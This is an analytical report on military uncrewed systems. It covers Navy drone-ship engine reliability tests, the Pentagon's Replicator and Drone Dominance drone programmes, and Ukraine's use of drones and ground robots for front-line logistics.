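The simplest way to estimate reliability is to assume a constant failure rate, meaning that a working engine is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its seven-hundredth. If M is the mean time between failures, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−t/M)

For a 90 percent chance of completing 720 hours, the mean time between failures, M, has to be 720 ÷ −ln(0.9), or about 6,800 hours, which is more than nine months of continuous running. An engine that fails every 720 hours on average has only about a 37 percent chance of running that long without a failure.

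| Mean time between failures | Chance of 720 hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| 313 hours | 10% |
| 720 hours | 37% |
| 1,900 hours | 68% |
| 6,800 hours | 90% |
| 71,600 hours | 99% |

A single successful test is weak evidence that an engine belongs near the bottom of this table. An engine with a mean time between failures of 313 hours would have a 10 percent chance of running for a month without failing, whether in a test or on a mission. One failure-free test of that length therefore shows, with 90 percent confidence, only that the engine's mean time between failures is above about 313 hours.

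The Navy would need 22 runs in a row without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that an engine has a 90 percent chance of completing the mission. That is about 15,800 hours of testing, or 22 months on one test stand. If the six systems were equally reliable and each had passed on the first attempt, their combined 4,320 hours would show a mean time between failures above about 1,900 hours. But they were different machines, and repeated attempts would weaken the result further. An engine that fails every 720 hours on average has a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries.

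The calculation leaves out everything engineers already knew about the engines. These were commercial diesels from established makers, and their service records are much better evidence than one month in a workshop. Their real reliability is probably far above 313 hours.

A constant failure rate also leaves out wear. Filters clog and oil deteriorates, so a freshly serviced engine may do better than the formula predicts in its first month and worse in its third. Badly assembled parts, however, tend to fail early, though the 100-hour preliminary run would have exposed some of them.

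The biggest omission is the ship's other systems. If a voyage depends on ten systems, such as steering, cooling and electrical power, and each has a 90 percent chance of lasting the month, the ship has only a 35 percent chance. Duplication helps a great deal. If either of two engines can move the ship, each needs a mean time between failures of only about 1,900 hours for a 90 percent chance that at least one lasts the month. That figure holds only if the engines fail independently, and a tank of dirty fuel could stop both.

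Shorter voyages also reduce the reliability a ship needs. For a 90 percent chance of success on a five-day voyage, a ship needs a mean time between failures of about 1,140 hours, a sixth of what it needs for a 30-day voyage. The Navy could therefore use less reliable ships if they stayed close to a port or to a crewed ship with mechanics aboard, but it would lose some of the benefit of sending them out alone.

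### The large ship disappears

After the first engine passed, Captain Kevin Smith, who ran the Navy's office for uncrewed and small vessels, said the Navy could move forward with developing and buying the LUSV. Instead, the Navy combined its large and medium vessels into one larger medium design. In Defense Daily's *Navy Surface Warfare Director Confirms Merging Medium And Large USV*, the Navy's surface warfare director said this would deliver the new forces faster and that the fleet did not need large or "exquisite" uncrewed ships.

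By summer 2025 the plan had become the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), a family of vessels that would carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers. The Navy cancelled MASC too the following winter. Rebecca Gassler, who heads the Navy's purchasing of robotic systems, told senators that part of MASC would have required another 12 to 18 months of prototyping. The replacement would get ships into production at least a year sooner, according to the transcript of the April 2026 hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

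Tests of much smaller drone boats, a type the Pentagon was also buying through its Replicator programme, showed that software could still fail. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled in a test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat and rode over its deck. These fast boats had different jobs from a 1,500-ton missile carrier, so the accident is weak evidence of how well a large ship would navigate, but it does show why a reliable engine isn't enough in water full of other vessels.

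A more relevant trial began that September. Defiant, a DARPA ship with no provision for a crew, covered more than 1,100 nautical miles (2,000 km) of open ocean in five days, Defense-Aerospace reported. It also demonstrated refuelling at sea with nobody aboard. The passage was encouraging, but it lasted only a sixth as long as the 720-hour engine tests.

### Thirty medium ships

Under the new approach, companies had to bring working ships instead of proposals. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that the Navy no longer wanted to pay for prototypes, because years of testing with vessels such as Sea Hunter had convinced it that the technology was ready. Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* that seven firms had qualified for trials.

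On 29 September 2026 the Navy ordered ten medium vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic Technologies. The vessels cost $40 million each on average, or $1.2 billion in all, and the first are due before the end of September 2027 (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). Leidos, which built Sea Hunter, was among the four firms that completed the trials but won no order.

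Schuler (2026) reported in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* that Saronic's 180-foot (55 m) Marauder went through more than 140 test scenarios before the award. The ship had only begun trials on the water in mid-June. Scenarios can test how a ship avoids traffic or responds to orders, but they don't replace a long uninterrupted run, because many mechanical faults appear only with time.

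Fuel may limit the Marauder before its engines do. The company gives its range as up to 5,400 nautical miles (10,000 km), according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). At a steady 10 knots (18.5 km/h), that would take 22.5 days. To stay out for 30 days, it would have to go slower, wait with its main engines idling or refuel at sea.

The ships will still need sailors and mechanics on shore. Gassler told the senators that the Navy expected to spend about $6.2 billion over several years, including upkeep, on about 70 medium vessels. That is roughly $89 million per vessel, more than twice the average purchase price in the September order. The estimate is rough because the Navy hasn't settled how many vessels it will own and how many contractors will run for it. Even if each ship had a 90 percent chance of getting through a month without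 engine failure, about three would break down at sea in the first month if all 30 went out at once.

The Navy plans to keep each vessel for only five years. This avoids some of the heavy overhauls that older ships need and limits the cost of choosing the wrong design. It does not help with breakdowns at sea, such as a filter that blocks in the third week of a voyage.

Seck (2026) reported on 29 October, in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, that a medium vessel had gone on its first deployment that autumn. It was almost certainly an older vessel, because the Navy had placed the new order only a month earlier. The deployment is a step towards regular use, but the Navy has not yet fielded these ships in numbers or adopted them.

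### Did the rule delay the ships or make them possible?

The Navy has presented the engine tests as an achievement. It called running for long periods without human help a "critical enabler" for uncrewed ships, and by April 2026 Gassler was saying that "the constraint is no longer engineering" but the Navy's ability to adopt new technology quickly. Officials who want money for ships have a reason to say the engineering is finished. The tests partly support that claim, but running an engine for a month on land is very different from running it for a month at sea.

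The harshest critics at that hearing blamed the Navy rather than the rule. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired it, complained that some admirals were opposing innovation. He also said that companies building uncrewed vessels didn't know what the Navy wanted, and that the Navy had planned to keep studying medium vessels until 2029.

The dates favour Scott's explanation. The 2021 act became law that January, and the first engine passed almost three years later. The rule held up formal development of the LUSV until then, although the Navy wanted land tests anyway and would probably have spent part of that time on them. The Navy ordered its 30 ships another 33 months later. The engine rule can't explain that second wait, during which the Navy changed its plans at least twice.

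It is harder to show that the rule made the ships possible. The rule gave six industry teams a reason to prove their engines before the Navy committed to a hull, which is much cheaper than discovering a bad engine afterwards. The best evidence of its value would be the same engines running for a month in the new ships.

Maintenance clearly limits what these ships can do, and better AI alone would not get an unreliable one through a month at sea, because software can't do physical work such as changing a filter. But the Navy lost interest in the LUSV after its engines had passed their tests, for reasons that had more to do with cost, speed of delivery and the kind of fleet it wanted. Maintenance therefore delayed the LUSV, but no operational constraint decided whether it was built.

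Congress has since moved towards a better test. The negotiated text of the 2026 defence act, released in December 2025, would require contracts for medium and large vessels to include a 720-hour (30-day) demonstration without maintenance or repair. TWZ reported that the demonstration would cover a range of key systems and that the Navy could not accept a vessel until it had succeeded. The Navy could therefore still order ships before the demonstration.

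The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes conditions that members of the House proposed in May 2026 for uncrewed ships. The Navy would have to certify that it had worked out how to use such a ship before accepting it. Another clause would require the ships to operate on their own when communications or satellite navigation fail.

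## Replicator: buying thousands of drones in two years

The Navy ordered its 30 uncrewed ships more than five years after Congress set the engine rule. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to move much faster with smaller machines. Within 18 to 24 months, its Replicator initiative would deliver "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, drones cheap enough to lose in large numbers. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Slow buying and production explain most of the shortfall, but the Pentagon also lacked software that could control many different drones at once.

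### The promise and the count

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that spreading a force's firepower across many cheap drones gives an enemy more targets, and the enemy may have to use an expensive missile to shoot down each one. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran the effort. Hicks expected it to cost $1 billion over two years.

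The Pentagon has named only some of the drones it chose. They include the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, which are loitering munitions (small flying bombs that circle until there is a target to dive into). It also chose two reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100, and several uncrewed boats.

The exact number of drones delivered is classified. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator, said at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that the team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service cites the same event for its statement that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds", so it isn't independent confirmation. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports similar remarks from several current and former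 officials. Allen had left a couple of months before the deadline, so the final count was probably somewhat higher. Most of the drones were Switchblades, according to Steckler.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon chose the right drones. The Congressional Research Service asks whether they can fly far enough for a war in the Pacific and cope with the weather there. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General studied how well the first systems chosen met the needs of the American command in that region, but its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is classified and has no redacted version.

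### Unfinished drones and slow production

The Pentagon selected some systems that were "unfinished or existed only as a concept", according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. Sources told The Washington Times (2025) much the same about companies new to defence work.

This was partly deliberate. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, said at Brookings that the team combined products that were ready for mass production with bets on new ones, knowing that new firms might not make hundreds or thousands of units in time. This approach is reasonable for developing suppliers but risky with a two-year deadline. An unfinished drone has no proven capability, so this cause is partly a failure of capability. Published accounts don't show how often the autonomy software was the unfinished part.

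The Switchblade was a finished product, but each one cost roughly $100,000. Ukrainian drones bought for the same purpose can cost as little as $300, according to Responsible Statecraft. Price alone doesn't explain the shortfall, because three thousand Switchblades would have cost about $300 million, less than a third of Replicator's planned budget.

The rate of production probably mattered more. Kumar recalled that the manufacturer was still making Switchblades "in the single digits" when Replicator selected them, without saying whether that meant per week or per month. Expanding a factory takes time, and the companies had little information to plan with. Some executives whose firms held Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that the Pentagon had never given them the target figure.

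Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing, which depends on China for batteries and other drone parts. Kumar thought Replicator's orders were too small to seriously strain the supply chains. Both may be right, since a factory can be slow to expand even when parts are plentiful, and better AI would not have sped up production in either case.

### Old contracts and split offices

Hicks gave Replicator no budget line of its own, hoping to deliver faster without "new bureaucracy". Much of the money came from the services, and two officials involved told Steckler that this slowed the work. Because the services were paying, they made the Replicator team use their existing contracts instead of quicker ones. A committee of the services also chose the aircraft, and Steckler suspects some of the officers on it lacked the technical knowledge to choose well.

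Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in testimony in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules.

Kumar and Allen remember the arrangements more favourably. Kumar said that the Pentagon already had enough unspent money and that Congress let the team move funds from research to production without a new request. Allen said the Navy had bought boats and software through "commercial solutions openings", in which the military describes a problem and companies offer products to solve it. The old contracts may therefore have delayed the aircraft more than the boats.

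The Switchblade is both an aircraft and a munition, so responsibility for it was also split, with one acquisition office managing the aircraft and another the munition. Steckler identifies this as a source of inefficiency but doesn't say how much delay it caused. The Pentagon has since replaced such offices with executives who each control a group of related weapons.

Politics may also have slowed purchases. One former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration at first treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it was a Biden-era project. Another said the services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy some itself. Both spoke anonymously, and former officials have a reason to blame their successors. The problems with contracts and offices, at any rate, had nothing to do with the quality of the AI.

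### Software for mixed groups of drones

The Pentagon hired seven software companies to help different drones work together under common control, so that commanders wouldn't need a separate system for each company's drones. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. After the drone-boat collision off California in the summer of 2025, DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also due to supply software for Replicator. Kumar first concentrated on hardware but came to see software as "the real challenge".

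Integration was part of the difficulty. Drones from different makers may use different radios and message formats, so a single control program may not be able to direct them all. The data needed to develop the software was scattered across the Pentagon, and Allen's team spent about six months gathering it. It was also unclear who would own and maintain software that all the services shared.

The remaining problems were with the software's capability. The software has to decide which drone goes where, keep the drones from colliding or attacking the same target, and reassign the work when the enemy shoots some down or jams their radios. This quickly gets harder as the group grows, because 10 drones form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, while 100 drones form 4,950.

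Groups of identical drones help separate these two explanations, because identical drones already share radios and message formats. Kumar said in August 2025 that "we're not there yet" even for identical drones, and thought the difficulty jumped at around 30 drones. Mixing manufacturers was therefore not the whole problem, and the coordination software was at least partly a failure of capability. This conclusion rests on one former official's judgement, and AI has improved a great deal since.

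Even so, weak software can't explain why the program fell thousands of drones short, because a drone that one soldier flies by hand still counts as delivered. Weak software mainly limited what a commander could have done with thousands of drones, although developing the software also took money and staff that could have gone into buying more.

### Drones without new doctrine

Steckler writes that Replicator brought no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Regional commanders did work out how they would use the drones in a war, according to Kumar, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, has spoken of making the Taiwan Strait a drone-filled "hellscape". But a battalion also has to know who carries the drones, who charges the batteries and who may launch them. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service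 still listed the number of operators, their training and the organisation of their units as open questions.

Allen's best example suggests that a capable unit can work out some of this for itself. An Army brigade that had no modern drones received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. In May 2025 its commander told the Replicator office that the drones had been among the brigade's most lethal weapons in recent exercises. The brigade's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. But this is one brigade's experience in exercises, as told by the man who ran the programme.

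Doctrine may have reduced demand for the drones as well. Allen argued that large numbers of drones are best at denial, which means keeping an enemy out of an area without controlling it, and that almost nobody in the American forces sees denial as their main job. A service with that view has less reason to spend its own money on drones when it also wants ships and aircraft.

Perfect autonomy would not have delivered thousands of drones by August 2025, because it would not have changed the contracts or expanded the factories. None of the five operational constraints explains most of the shortfall either. Integration and doctrine affected how useful the drones were after delivery more than how many were delivered.

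### The defenders' case

Replicator's former leaders say the program had aims beyond reaching its target number. In Kumar's account, Hicks believed that the Pentagon struggled with new technology more because of its culture than because of its budget or legal powers. She wanted senior leaders to solve the problem once, for one kind of weapon, and then repeat the method for others. Kumar said a concrete target helped because it forced the team to deal with each obstacle as it came up instead of attempting a general reform.

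Small companies had no common standard for cybersecurity, so the Replicator team created a process that later programmes could use. Allen thinks Replicator's greatest effect will be at sea, because it pushed the Navy to buy uncrewed boats from new suppliers. Doug Beck, who led DIU until August 2025, told The Washington Times that the purchasing reforms Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that November took the same work further.

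This defence has some merit, but it is much harder to check than a count of drones. Politicians and officials had tried for decades to reform military purchasing, so Hegseth's reforms might have come without Replicator. Kumar and Allen also weakened the claim that others can repeat the method. When asked how the Pentagon might run 50 such projects, both said that senior leaders could not give them all enough attention, and Allen added that few programme managers were as good as Replicator's. Allen expected the services to manage five or six similar efforts without that help, though.

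Allen said Replicator had taken many units "from zero to one", but that land forces probably needed about ten times as many drones as it had delivered.

### LUCAS: a copied drone in a war

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, reached combat much faster. Steckler reports that SpektreWorks, an American company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. American forces were using the drone in the war with Iran less than a year later.

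The most important difference was probably the design. LUCAS is a copy of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine. The war had already shown that such a drone was useful, so SpektreWorks didn't have to find that out. The basic Shahed also needs little autonomy. It flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch, so it can be effective without the coordination software that caused so many problems in Replicator.

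The project took longer than the contract date suggests. Kumar, who left DIU in early 2025, said the office had started work on a copy of the Shahed before he left. Some of the project's apparent speed therefore came from work that Replicator's own managers had begun.

SpektreWorks's small size is by itself a weak explanation for its speed. A small company with one urgent product may well move faster than a large one, but Replicator also bought from small newcomers, and some people blamed them for the program's delays.

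LUCAS saw combat so soon because of the war. In peacetime, the same drone might have spent the year in storage or on test ranges. But the war doesn't explain why the company won its contract or built its first drones quickly, because the contract came before the war.

LUCAS is also better evidence of speed than of large numbers. Kumar said the target price for a copy of the Shahed would be $10,000 to $50,000. If LUCAS falls within that range, $30 million spent entirely on drones would buy 600 to 3,000 of them. Steckler notes that it remains unclear how many SpektreWorks can make.

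### A new home and a bigger budget

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. Some insiders told The Washington Times that this might make it harder for the rest of the military to benefit. Others thought it was a good choice because special forces have long experience developing new equipment. The counter-drone half of Replicator, which the Pentagon had added in 2024, went to a separate task force.

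DAWG then asked for far more money than Replicator had ever had. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the request for fiscal 2027 at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. This increase of about 240 times is misleading, because the request probably includes spending that used to appear elsewhere in the budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it brings together "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 defence bills when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them, so the money was still only a request.

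An opinion article in Defense One (2026) welcomed the move from Replicator's improvised arrangements to permanent funding with more emphasis on software, but objected that the Pentagon was proposing to spend as much as a whole military service before deciding on the rules for using swarms.

### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon has meanwhile bought simpler drones in larger numbers. Its Drone Dominance programme runs contests, called Gauntlets, for more than $1 billion in contracts and buys drones from the companies that do best. Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera.

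A drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner, Skycutter, won the first contest, which ended in March 2026. The pilot controls the drone through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it. The judges, who considered ease of use and speed of production among other things, gave it 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch of drones and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services, as Edwards (2026) reports in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*.

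That is probably more drones in three months than Replicator delivered in almost two years. But Replicator was also buying boats and long-range weapons and trying to make different machines work together, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The Pentagon got its numbers partly by choosing drones that need less autonomy.

Bigger orders soon exposed the manufacturing weakness Kumar had expected. In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that a lack of parts was delaying the 11 winning companies. The next month, the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second contest, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

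Those drones will need pilots. Steckler writes that the Army's new course for drone operators lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while soldiers in Ukraine say an FPV pilot takes about three months to become even minimally effective. The 60,000 drones could therefore reach the services well before there are enough people to fly them properly.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the single drone headquarters meant to speed up the use of drones and robots across the American forces. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and is to have "service-like authorities", or powers similar to those of the Army or Navy. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that robotics has "enormous implications for equipment, doctrine, organization" and older assumptions about war.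 Owen West, previously DIU's director, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the temporary team preparing the command.

The plan addresses several of Replicator's problems. A single headquarters could give shared software a permanent owner. Hegseth also wants drone buyers to work directly with drone users, and promised new military specialities so that operators can make a career of robotics. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises an open letter in which West and Strasiser promised to give front-line units more say over purchases. They intend to judge success by how quickly troops with a problem in the field get a solution they can use in quantity.

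Putting one command in charge involves a trade-off. Kumar believed that Replicator had worked as well as it did because the services ran the purchases and so felt responsible for the results. If a central command takes over, they may care less about drones they didn't choose. However, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own branch of the new command, which may keep them involved. Reorganisation will help less with shortages of parts, and it can't by itself produce software that coordinates hundreds of drones.

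The command also needs congressional approval. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt plans to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. West and Strasiser wrote in their November memo that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

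## Drones and ground robots in Ukraine: which limits war removed

The Pentagon ran Replicator in peacetime. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and needs drones and robots to survive, so its experience shows which limits a country can remove when it has to. The war mostly removed slow approval, small production runs and official scepticism, but short battery life, jamming, breakdowns and long pilot training remained. People still control almost all of these machines, largely because of the limits of the AI.

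Aerial drones have become Ukraine's main weapon at the front. They account for nearly 85 percent of the enemy targets destroyed there and 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute.

### Approval and production

Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, Steckler reports. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, also began with an urgent request. It first flew a year after the 2012 contract, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019.

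Ukraine saved time by moving much of the testing to the front. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works when a failed drone costs a few hundred dollars and has nobody aboard. Ukraine mostly buys machines that need little review, which is partly why it approves them quickly. Testing at the front would be a poor way to assess a large autonomous aircraft, which could kill friendly troops if it failed.

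Production sped up even more than approval did. Ukraine made a few thousand aerial drones in 2022, according to Washington Monthly (2026). It made nearly 2 million in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by a Washington think tank based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ground robots started later. Ukrainian companies delivered 2,000 to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

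The war made Ukraine want many drones, and cheap labour and parts helped it make them. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of the pay for similar work in the United States. Ukrainian companies also use cheap Chinese parts, which the United States restricts in its own weapons. The United States might therefore produce far fewer drones at first if it faced the same emergency.

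Official scepticism was another early obstacle. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Steckler that Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small FPV attack drones, and later drones on fibre-optic cables, because both seemed too low-tech. The leaders accepted the drones when front-line units demanded them and Russia had already gained an advantage.

### The first American drones

American drones did badly in Ukraine at first, and many Ukrainian soldiers criticised them. One of these drones was the Switchblade, a $100,000 loitering munition that the US later bought through its Replicator programme. Steckler explains that the Switchblade's initial tests had not prepared it for such intense electronic warfare. Its price made this worse, because a unit can afford to lose far more of the cheaper Ukrainian drones to jamming.

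Some American companies did better after they began testing at the front and designing for mass production. Companies backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, make interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions. In December 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reported that an AI-powered interceptor from one Schmidt-linked company had brought down a jet-powered Russian Geran-5 drone, a first for Ukraine. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, and one interception doesn't show how often the weapon works. Still, these successes suggest that inadequate testing and high prices had hurt American companies more than a lack of engineering skill.

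### Robots on the supply route

Russian drones watch the roads behind the Ukrainian front and attack almost anything that moves. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies used to reach the front. A truck took them to a depot in the rear, soldiers moved them to pickups and then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally somebody carried them on foot. Each transfer reduced the load and gave Russian observers a pattern to spot. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

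Ground robots now cover much of the last 10 to 15 km to the front. The 3rd Assault Brigade's machines can carry up to 450 lb (204 kg), slightly more than the US Marines' noisy robot mule, and have quiet electric motors. Sofia Menichuk, who runs a treatment point for the brigade's wounded, told Kyiv Post that this keeps engine noise from revealing an evacuation. The robots are also cheap, at about $11,300 each. Ukraine's forces received 1,028 of them through a defence ministry marketplace for about $11.6 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is pushing to move all frontline logistics onto robots*.

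The defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026, 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November. UNITED24 Media reports that units log each mission in Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management software, and that specialists from a government technology office check the results. The count is part of a scheme that awards units points to spend on equipment, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain all of a fourfold rise in ten months, however.

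*Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in the German newspaper Bild, says that Ukraine uses more than 1,000 ground robots a day. It also gives October's total as 31,398 missions, which works out to 1,013 a day. The "1,000 robots" are probably missions, and fewer machines may be in use each day.

Ukraine accepts heavy losses of robots to keep these routes open. CEPA, an American think tank, describes the roads to the city of Kostiantynivka as littered with destroyed robots. In one case, seven robots were sent to rescue a Ukrainian soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain stopped the first six, and the seventh brought the soldier back after a 64 km journey. Kyiv Post gives a base price of about $22,000 for the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots, and at that price the six would have cost about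 $130,000. Six failures in seven attempts would probably have ended the programme in a peacetime trial, but in Ukraine the alternative was to send more soldiers down the same route.

Ground robots also fight, though much less often. In 2025 a robot with a heavy machine gun held a crossroads for 45 days while its operator sat about 10 km away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Operators of the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle had to stay within 2 km of it. The Ukrainian robot had a Starlink satellite receiver, Kyiv Post reports, and guarding a crossroads takes much less steering than scouting ahead of tanks. Aerial drones watched for approaching Russians so the operator knew when to shoot. Holding the position still required people to recharge and reload the robot.

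### What the 80 and 90 percent figures measure

The more specific sources report that robots carry 80 or 90 percent of supplies in particular Ukrainian units or cities, while many articles give these figures for Ukraine's whole front line. The Modern War Institute gives 80 percent for supply operations in the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 percent for the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Bidochko gives "up to 90 percent" for deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment.

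Later reports applied these figures to the whole front. Washington Technology attributed to Kryzhanivska the statement that robots perform 80 percent of front-line logistics, and Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) repeated it as fact without naming the analyst. eWeek's *Ukrainian War Robots, Drones Hit Front Lines, Testing Russia’s Firepower*, citing the Guardian, applied the 90 percent figure to the entire army's logistics. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a battalion commander estimated the share at 80 percent for the Third Army Corps, which grew out of the 3rd Assault Brigade.

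| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Supply operations of the 3rd Assault Brigade | Modern War Institute |
| About 80% | Wounded soldiers of the same brigade whom robots evacuate | Kyiv Post |
| About 80% | Front-line logistics of the Third Army Corps, by one commander's estimate | EconoTimes |
| 80% | Logistics along the whole front | Washington Technology, Small Wars Journal |
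| 90% | Supply operations in Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad | Modern War Institute |
| Up to 90% | Deliveries of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment | Bidochko |
| 90% | Logistics of the whole army | eWeek |

The 3rd Assault Brigade is not representative of the rest of the army. In July 2025 Viktor Pavlov, one of its officers, said the brigade had 50 to 60 percent of all the robotic systems in Ukraine's forces (Media Center Ukraine, *3rd Assault Brigade accounts for 50-60% of all robotic systems*, 2025). Bidochko reports that its robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, up from 30 tons a year earlier. At 204 kg a trip, that is almost 1,500 full loads, or about a fifth of the missions the ministry recorded that month in the whole country, which has more than a hundred brigades.

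Other evidence casts doubt on the 80 percent figure for the whole front. Bidochko writes that heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions, which leaves little for ground robots to carry there. A company commander in the Khartiia Corps told NV, a Ukrainian news site, that finding enough robots was the biggest problem. The company had converted machine-gun robots to carry supplies and could no longer do some of its fire-support missions.

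The share of deliveries made by robots can't be calculated from the ministry's count alone, because that also requires the number made by people, trucks and aerial drones. The safest conclusion is that robots carry most of the supplies for some well-equipped units and in some of the most dangerous places. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants them to carry all front-line supplies.

Small Wars Journal (September 2025) quoted an officer who said that 47 percent of ground-robot missions were for supply or evacuation. Bidochko reports that the share is about 95 percent in the 3rd Assault Brigade, where only 2 percent of missions involve combat. Both figures are shares of robot missions. A unit whose only robot did nothing but deliver water would score 100 percent, so neither figure measures the share of supplies that robots carry.

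### Batteries, radios and repairs

Power still limits the robots. A spokesperson for the Third Army Corps told Washington Technology that there is "never enough" battery charge. Units fit bigger batteries or give each robot two to four batteries. This keeps the robots moving, but someone has to carry, charge and swap the batteries, and a heavier battery reduces how much cargo a robot can carry.

Radio links still fail. Ukrainian units switch between Starlink, direct radio, fibre-optic cable and relay drones, depending on the terrain and the jamming. The Modern War Institute reports that Starlink sometimes provides as little as 10 megabits per second, and the poor video makes ground robots hard to drive. One remedy is a mesh network, in which each drone, robot and ground station passes on messages for the others, so a command can take another route when jamming blocks one link. Ryan O'Leary,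 who commanded a company of foreign volunteers in Ukraine, told Asia Times that such networks are "essentially a prerequisite" for using ground robots in large numbers.

Friendly units also interfere with each other, and adding drones makes this worse. Hundreds of drones may be in the air over one stretch of front, sharing a limited number of radio channels. Two pilots on the same channel can lose their video or see each other's. A jammer that protects a trench from Russian drones can also bring down a Ukrainian one overhead. To prevent this, units have to agree in advance who uses which frequency and when the jammers switch off, which is difficult when the enemy keeps forcing them to change frequencies.

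The catapults for larger drones are also scarce, and they break after about twenty launches. A unit that launches five drones a day from one catapult would need to repair it about every four days.

For other repairs, Ukrainian brigades put workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions. The workshops make spare parts, change radio frequencies and return damaged machines within hours, whereas American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan used to ship broken robots back to Massachusetts. Ukraine's approach works, but it takes skilled people, and they have to repair many different machines. A Ukrainian interviewed by TWZ counted 280 companies making 550 models of ground robot. Competition on that scale probably improves the designs, but a workshop can't keep spares for every model.

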